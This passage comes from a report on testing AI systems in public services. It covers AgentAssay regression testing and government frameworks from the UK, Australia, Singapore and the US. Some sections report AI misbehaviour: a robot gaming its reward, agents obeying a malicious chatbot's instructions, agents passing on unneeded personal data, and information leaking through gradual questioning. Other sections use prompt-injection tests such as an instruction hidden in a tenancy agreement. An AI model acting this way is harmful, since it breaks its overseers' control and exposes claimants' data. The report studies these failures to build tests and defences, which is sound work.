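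Repeating the full test after every small edit would be wasteful. Richard and colleagues suggest, as one approach, change-control plans like those the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical devices. Under such a plan, the owner gets approval in advance for a limited range of changes. For example, the benefits team might be allowed to correct the wording of the agent's messages after rerunning 50 scenarios, but have to reopen the assurance case if it adds any new tool. If the team adds a second agent, it should test the two together.

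Memory is the hardest trigger to notice because nobody makes a change on a particular day. If the team lets the agent keep notes between cases, the team can save a copy of the agent with the memory it had at release. Each week, the team sends a sample of live requests to both versions, with stand-ins for the tools, and compares the results. If the release copy hands over 12 of 100 cases to a caseworker and the working agent hands over only 4, the notes have probably changed how the agent decides when to stop. The team can then remove the notes a few at a time to find which are responsible.

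Deleting a bad note may not fix the problem, because the agent may have copied it into a summary or passed it to another agent. An old note can also remain alongside its correction. To trace the copies, the service must record the source and time of every note when the agent writes it. Richard and colleagues find that deployed systems rarely do this.

### AgentAssay and regression tests

A regression test checks whether a change has made a system worse. With ordinary software, any changed result is suspicious. An agent's results vary even when nothing has changed, so the test has to distinguish a real decline from chance. AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's open-source tool, does this in two ways.

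The first compares pass rates. AgentAssay reports a regression only if the pass rate falls by more than a threshold the team chose beforehand and the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. It passes the new version only if there were enough runs to detect such a fall. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

The second compares how the agent works. The tool turns the log of each run into a "behavioural fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing things such as the tools used, the number of steps and the output length. A statistical test then compares the fingerprints of the old and new versions. If the benefits agent started querying payroll data three times per case instead of once, the fingerprint would change even if every address was still right.

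AgentAssay also saves money by reusing logs. For example, it can run a policy check on stored logs without calling the model again. The main experiment compared five approaches using four models on online shopping, customer support and programming tasks. Bhardwaj repeated each comparison 25 times, giving 1,250 results. The table leaves out one approach that performed almost the same as the one in the third row.

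| Approach | New agent runs per check | Reported detection of changes in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Pass rate, stopping early | 22 | 0% |
| Fingerprints, stopping early | 20 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored logs | 0 | 94% |

The zeros for the pass-rate tests are correct, because the agents passed every run and there was no fall to detect. The 86% refers to other differences in behaviour, which may or may not matter to a user. Tests with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation, so the experiment can't show how often fingerprints catch a real regression. Elsewhere, the paper gives 79% and 98% for the last two rows.

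The 78% saving from stopping early depended on the agents never failing, so the test always finished after 22 runs. For an agent with a true pass rate of 90%, Bhardwaj calculates a saving of about half. The saving in the last row isn't available for a version that has never run, because no logs of it exist. Bhardwaj acknowledges that checking a new version for regressions needs new runs, though the old version's logs can serve as the baseline.

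The runs were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens (words or parts of words) in the first set of experiments, depending on the model. Bhardwaj did not test agents that take hundreds of steps, or agents under attack. The statistics assume that runs are independent and that the model does not change. These assumptions fail if a supplier reuses stored answers or updates the model during testing.

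A changed fingerprint gives the benefits team good reason to read some logs, but not enough reason by itself to block a release. The team can run the missing experiment on its own agent using mutation testing, another AgentAssay method, which deliberately damages the agent to check whether the tests detect the damage. The team could delete the prompt's instruction about identity checks, remove a tool or substitute a weaker model. If the checker still blocks every unchecked save, the pass rate might hardly change, but the fingerprint should show the extra blocked calls.

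## What governments ask of public bodies

Several governments have published guidance on how public bodies should test AI, so the benefits team doesn't have to plan its testing from scratch. The documents cover different kinds of system, and only some are binding. Under all of them, the team still has to decide how good a result has to be.

### The UK testing framework

The Cross-Government Testing Community's framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is the broadest of these documents because it covers all four kinds of system. It is a shared baseline that departments can adapt, but does not replace any legal requirement.

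Its 11 principles set the general approach. Testers should start testing early, use realistic conditions, examine the data, test an agent's autonomy over long unattended periods, retest after changes and match their effort to the risk. They should also check that people can understand the system's decisions, write test cases for ethical risks, look for unintended behaviour and make sure that the system fails safely. They should measure speed and resilience as well as accuracy.

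The framework then lists 21 quality attributes, from fairness and security to accessibility and ease of maintenance, and suggests how to test each one. To test autonomy, for example, testers push the system outside its operating envelope and check that it hands over to a person. The framework spreads the attributes over seven stages: planning, data preparation, training, validation, operational readiness, deployment and monitoring.

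At the operational readiness stage, before deployment, the team should have ways to override the system, shut it down and undo its decisions, and should be able to measure their use. Under the framework, a high override rate is a possible sign of poor performance or low trust. Shutdown time is easy to neglect. If the benefits agent takes 40 seconds to stop and saves an address every five seconds, it will change eight more addresses after someone gives the order.

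The tests themselves come in nine modules, and a team chooses among them according to the type of system and the risk.

| Module | A possible test for the benefits service |
|---|---|
| Data and input validation | Does the service reject a date of birth in the future? |
| Functionality | Does the rule checker refuse an income of exactly £20,000? |
| Bias and fairness | How often does the review model wrongly flag each age group? |
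| Explainability and transparency | Can a caseworker tell why the model selected a claim? |
| Robustness and adversarial testing | Does the agent obey an instruction hidden in a tenancy agreement? |
| Performance and efficiency | How quickly does the assistant reply when 5,000 people are using it? |
| System and integration | Do the agent's figures reach the rule checker unchanged? |
| User acceptance and ethical review | Can claimants use the assistant, and will an oversight body approve it? |
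| Continuous monitoring and improvement | Does anyone get an alert when claimants start sending more photographs? |

The advice in the functionality module differs by kind of system. Testers run each rule separately in a rule-based system and measure a trained model's performance on data held back from training. For generated text, they combine automatic scores with human judgement and try adversarial prompts. They test agents in varied scenarios and check that an agent can't earn its reward without doing the task.

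### Weak points in the UK framework

The automatic scores are a poor choice for a chat assistant. The framework's examples, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Reference words it contains |
|---|---|---|
| You must not report the new job immediately | No | 7 of 7 |
| Tell us straight away when your partner starts work | Yes | 0 of 7 |

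The simplest version of ROUGE gives the dangerous answer 100% and the correct one zero. But the framework suggests using these scores for translation, where the reference wording is a better guide, and combines them with human evaluation. A benefits team would still do better to check each claim in an answer, as IMDA's Starter Kit suggests.

The framework's example of an agent is a cleaning robot that exploits its scoring by staying near its charging dock instead of cleaning. This is a useful warning for developers who write the reward used to train their robot, but a public body will usually buy a model that a supplier has already trained, so it never sees the reward. The agent that the UK Government is considering for people moving home would need tests of identity checks, permissions and tool calls, which the functionality advice for agents doesn't mention.

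For high-risk systems, the framework calls for "exhaustive testing", possibly with formal verification or an external audit. Exhaustive testing and formal verification are feasible for small programs such as the rule checker, but not for the chat assistant or the agent's language model.

The framework also includes sample results, such as a fairness test that passes because no disparity exceeds 3%. A hurried team could copy this illustrative threshold. If the 3% means percentage points, a model that wrongly flags 1% of one group and 3.9% of another would pass, even though the second group's rate is almost four times as high.

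The June 2025 beta still appears to be the current version, and the last review in its log was in August 2025. CDDO's *Reference Operating Model* (2026) is newer but is a separate document about governing AI services as a whole.

### Australia's technical standard

Australia's rules are more formal. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which advises the Australian Government on digital projects, released a technical standard for AI in July 2025. It consists of numbered statements, each with criteria marked as required or recommended.

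"Required" has a limited meaning here. The Digital Transformation Agency's introduction to the standard says that agencies must satisfy these criteria to meet the standard, and that agencies that adopt it are accountable for meeting it. By contrast, the Australian Government Architecture's separate *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* is mandatory for non-corporate departments and agencies, which are legally part of the Commonwealth itself. Some of the standard's required criteria also reflect existing law, which agencies must obey whether or not they adopt the standard.

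The explanatory notes under each criterion are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, for example, agencies must reduce bias in the testing process. Giving testers "a degree of independence" from developers appears in the notes as a way to do this, so an agency could apparently meet the criterion in another way.

To decide whether a test has passed, Statement 26 sensibly suggests repeating tests when results vary, using metamorphic tests when no exact answer exists, and comparing the system with the manual process or older software it would replace. The agency sets the thresholds. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27* requires further tests of performance, human control, explainability, calibration and logging. A person must also check the design of the tests.

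These statements apply to formal testing, in which the agency tests a fixed version and uses the results to decide whether to deploy it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* warns that a system can change without a new version if it learns while running, so developers or suppliers should confirm whether theirs does.

The standard excludes automated decision-making, robotic process automation and scripts that a person could follow, though agencies may voluntarily apply it to them. The benefits rule checker would probably fall outside it, as would Robodebt, which needed no trained model. An Australian agency should not assume that software outside the standard is low-risk.

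### What Australia adds for agents

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June 2026. The addendum describes itself as best-practice guidance that agencies using agents are "expected to apply", yet it lists its criteria under the heading "Agencies must". The most natural reading is that these criteria are also conditions for meeting the standard, not separate legal duties.

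The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies not to go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that the data's quality, governance and security suit an AI agent's level of autonomy. For the benefits agent, that would mean checking the payroll data before building anything that acts on it.

Statement AGT.6 covers testing. The Digital Transformation Agency divides it into four criteria.

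| Criterion | What agencies evaluate | Example for the benefits agent | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT.6.1: robustness | Unexpected inputs, compliance with limits, task success | A payslip is too blurred to read | The number of tests and the success rate required |
| AGT.6.2: tools | Choice of tool, accuracy of inputs, cost, speed, recovery from faults | The agent must send the right postcode to the address tool | How many wrong calls are acceptable |
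| AGT.6.3: environment | The influence of connected systems and data, and whether the agent stays within its limits | An uploaded letter contains an instruction | How much influence is too much |
| AGT.6.4: memory | Updating, accurate retrieval and speed | The agent must use a corrected address instead of the old one | How many retrieval errors are acceptable |

The criteria on tools and memory improve on general advice about AI because they direct testers to the parts where agents often fail. But some of the details are less useful. AGT.6.1 includes letting an agent evaluate its own output in a second stage of reasoning. This is a design feature rather than a test, and an agent that misread £8,400 as £4,800 might make the same mistake twice. AGT.6.3 includes "ensuring" that the environment does not negatively influence the agent, which no test can do.

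The memory criterion has another gap, because an agent can remember one claimant's exception accurately and still be wrong to apply it to everyone.

Like IMDA's Starter Kit, the standard reasonably avoids setting a single pass mark. But an agency that runs ten tests and accepts seven passes could claim to have measured its agent's success rate, as could one that runs 10,000. The standard could require agencies to record the number of runs and the pass mark before testing, without setting either itself.

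The addendum's approach to supervision may also be too weak for some agents. The Digital Transformation Agency gives the example of a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and intervene when needed. People watching the benefits agent would often intervene too late.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's framework covers only agents built on generative AI. IMDA published it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary and applies to businesses as well as public bodies.

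Under the framework's four dimensions, organisations should limit the risks before they build an agent, make particular people accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and give users the information and training they need. Testing is part of the third dimension, technical controls, though the first also affects it. IMDA recommends that organisations assessing the risks map how untrusted data could move through the system. In the benefits service, an uploaded tenancy agreement can affect the agent's reading, then the saved address, then where a letter is sent, and each of those links needs a test.

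Before release, IMDA suggests testing four things:

- whether the agent completes the whole task accurately
- whether it follows policy and asks for human approval when required
- whether it calls the right tools in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions
- how it responds to errors and unusual cases

This list is more precise than AGT.6 about the order of steps and approvals, so testers using it would be more likely to catch an agent that saved an address before checking the claimant's identity. IMDA also recommends testing agents separately and together, repeating tests with small changes and using a realistic environment. It does not set a pass mark or say how many times to run each test.

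In case studies, Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer screen as a person would. One agent helped people apply for social assistance, and testers gave it personal details that the application didn't need. The agent included them in a significant number of cases. According to its recorded reasoning, it sometimes classed the details as relevant and sometimes worked on the assumption that it had to pass on everything it received. The benefits team could copy this test by adding an unrelated medical letter to a claimant's documents.

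In another test, agents were checking the safety of chatbots when a malicious chatbot told them to open particular web addresses. Some agents did, though IMDA does not report how often.

In a third case, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested access to information through a property company's agent, using seven user accounts and four subject areas. Testers logged in as people with restricted access and gradually moved towards questions the agent should not answer for them. They also gave the agent partly correct information to see whether it would fill in the rest. An agent could leak another office's claims to a caseworker in the same way, even if it refused every direct request for them.

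### OpenClaw

In May 2026 IMDA published a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. It can compile research, answer customers and debug code. It was released with few security controls. IMDA's concerns include weak access control, exposure of sensitive data, unsafe third-party add-ons and attackers planting false information in its memory.

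IMDA applied its four dimensions to OpenClaw with help from government agencies and companies that had experimented with it. It advises against using OpenClaw unmodified in critical systems or installing it on devices that hold sensitive data. It recommends that organisations use several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access, and give each agent its own identity and passwords. Where possible, it says, organisations should enforce human approval through software rather than through instructions in the prompt.

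The most useful test in the case study is to attempt forbidden actions and confirm that the restrictions stop them. Testers don't need to predict what the agent will choose to do. A public body could test the limits on an AI assistant for staff in an afternoon by telling it to read a protected folder, message an outside address and install an add-on. If all three attempts fail, the body has evidence that those restrictions work, though it still doesn't know whether the assistant gives good answers.

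### Federal requirements in the United States

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, set binding AI rules for them in memorandum M-25-21. Its testing rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Whether a system qualifies depends on its effect, so the benefits review model could qualify even if a drafting tool in the same office did not.

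Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. It must also write an impact assessment that includes an independent review from within the agency. If the agency can't access the model or its data, it must test from outside, for example by sending queries and examining the answers. After release, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply, allowed their chief AI officers to grant waivers and left agencies to set their own pass marks.

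These rules do not explain how to test an agent. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agents with three aims: to support industry-led standards, to develop open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and to fund or carry out research on agents' security and identity. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), published by ANSI, a private body that coordinates American standards, reports that research and guidelines would follow. The launch did not give agencies a test to run.

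### Questions from the UK's auditor

The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives audit committees questions about testing to put to managers. Before a pilot, they can ask how the organisation will measure success and what evidence will lead it to stop, expand or redesign the project. Before wider use, they can ask whether there is "a robust, planned and resourced testing regime".

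A manager could simply answer yes to that last question. The committee would learn more by asking to see three failed tests and what the team did about each. If the team has no failed tests, its tests were probably too easy.

The guide is particularly useful on what can go wrong between a pilot and full use. It warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls, and that old computer systems can cause problems that a small trial didn't reveal. It also notes that other people's AI can change a service's workload. If claimants start using chatbots to write their applications, the benefits office may receive many more claims, some of them repetitive or fraudulent. The review model would then face a different mix of claims even though the office had changed nothing.

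### How they compare

| | UK framework | Australian standard and addendum | Singapore's agent framework | US memorandum | National Audit Office guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Optional baseline | Conditions for meeting the standard | Voluntary | Binding on federal agencies | Guidance |
| Systems covered | All four kinds | AI models and agents, but not automated decision-making as such | Agents built on generative AI | High-impact AI | AI in general |
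| Tests named | Nine modules | Performance, human control, explainability, calibration and logging; four more criteria for agents | Task execution, policy compliance, tool use, robustness | Tests that reflect real use | Bias tests and a general testing regime |
| Pass marks | Illustrations only | Set by the agency | Set by the organisation | Set by the agency | None |
| Independent review | External assessors where applicable | Some separation of testers and developers suggested | Regular audits | Required, within the agency | Challenge from the audit committee |
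| After release | Monitoring, retests and audits | Monitoring, periodic review and shutdown controls | Gradual rollout, monitoring and continued tests | Monitoring, oversight and appeals | Questions about continued safety |

A document's legal force is a poor guide to its usefulness to a tester. The American memorandum is binding but gives little detail on method, while Singapore's voluntary framework has the most detailed advice on agents. A British benefits team could reasonably plan the whole service with the UK framework and use Singapore's tests for its agent, but it would still have to choose every number itself.

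Independent review is weak throughout, so the team should bring in an outside assessor for the agent even where no rule requires one.

### Two stages that get little attention

*Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026) examines four other documents that British departments often encounter: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the OECD's AI Principles, the EU AI Act and the UK government's AI Playbook. Its author, a doctoral researcher at the University of Portsmouth, rated how fully each one covers four stages of an AI system's life. Coverage is "dense" if the document names an activity and gives some detail on how to do it, "partial" if it only names the activity, and "implicit" if the reader has to infer it.

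| Stage | NIST | OECD | EU AI Act | UK AI Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Dense | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Activation | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Implicit |
| Live operation | Partial | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Learning from operation | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Partial |

At activation, a team records what normal operation looks like so that it can recognise a change later. For the benefits agent, the record would include the share of cases it hands over and the share of documents that are photographs.

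Learning from operation means sharing lessons with other organisations as well as using them internally. Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan both misused averaged earnings, and Robodebt began a month before Michigan stopped making automatic findings of fraud. A public account of Michigan's mistakes might have helped an Australian tester recognise the same fault. The National Audit Office, which expects some pilots to fail, similarly calls for ways to share what pilots reveal.

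The mapping is one person's judgement. The author runs a company that makes tools for activation and monitoring, and discloses this as a material conflict of interest. But the paper gives the passages behind each rating, so readers can check them. The mapping doesn't include the UK, Australian or Singaporean testing documents described above. The UK testing framework covers activation a little better, because it recommends recording baseline figures at deployment, although its examples concern speed and capacity rather than the quality of decisions.

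### Evidence of use

Some public bodies have published evidence that they test AI and act on the results. GDS says its tests of GOV.UK Chat gave it the confidence to open the assistant to more people. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested AI coding agents for known weaknesses and then released them in phases. From October 2025, only its own staff could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools.

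GovTech used the first phase to prepare for the second, in which other agencies, and later contractors, would get access. It built central logging and a route to approved tools, then had testers attack the new safeguards. It also found that people had to approve too many small actions, so it let users run the agents in a sealed environment where some commands needed no approval. This is a good example of testing people's role in a system as well as the software, though GovTech's account gives no error rates.

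Public records could make such evidence easier to compare. British central government bodies must publish records of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. But published records can be incomplete. For example, the DWP withheld its description of the data used to train its Advances model.

None of this shows that following a framework reduces failures. GDS and GovTech might have tested just as carefully without one, and neither account compares results with those of a similar body that used a different approach. *Beyond the Questionnaire* acknowledges the same limit. Its author discussed the proposed model with officials about six times but has not tested whether it improves results.

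The paper outlines a trial in three to five departments. Researchers would measure how quickly each department detects and escalates problems, and how often the same kind of problem recurs, for six to 12 months before the department adopts the model and at least 18 months afterwards. Where possible, they would compare these departments with others that had not adopted the model.

Such a trial would be worthwhile, but it could easily miss a real benefit. If each department normally has two serious incidents a year, five departments would have about 15 in 18 months, and a fall to 10 could be due to chance. Better monitoring might even raise the count, because departments would notice incidents they used to miss. Researchers could get a clearer answer by planting the same 50 faults in a test copy of each department's system and counting how many its staff find.
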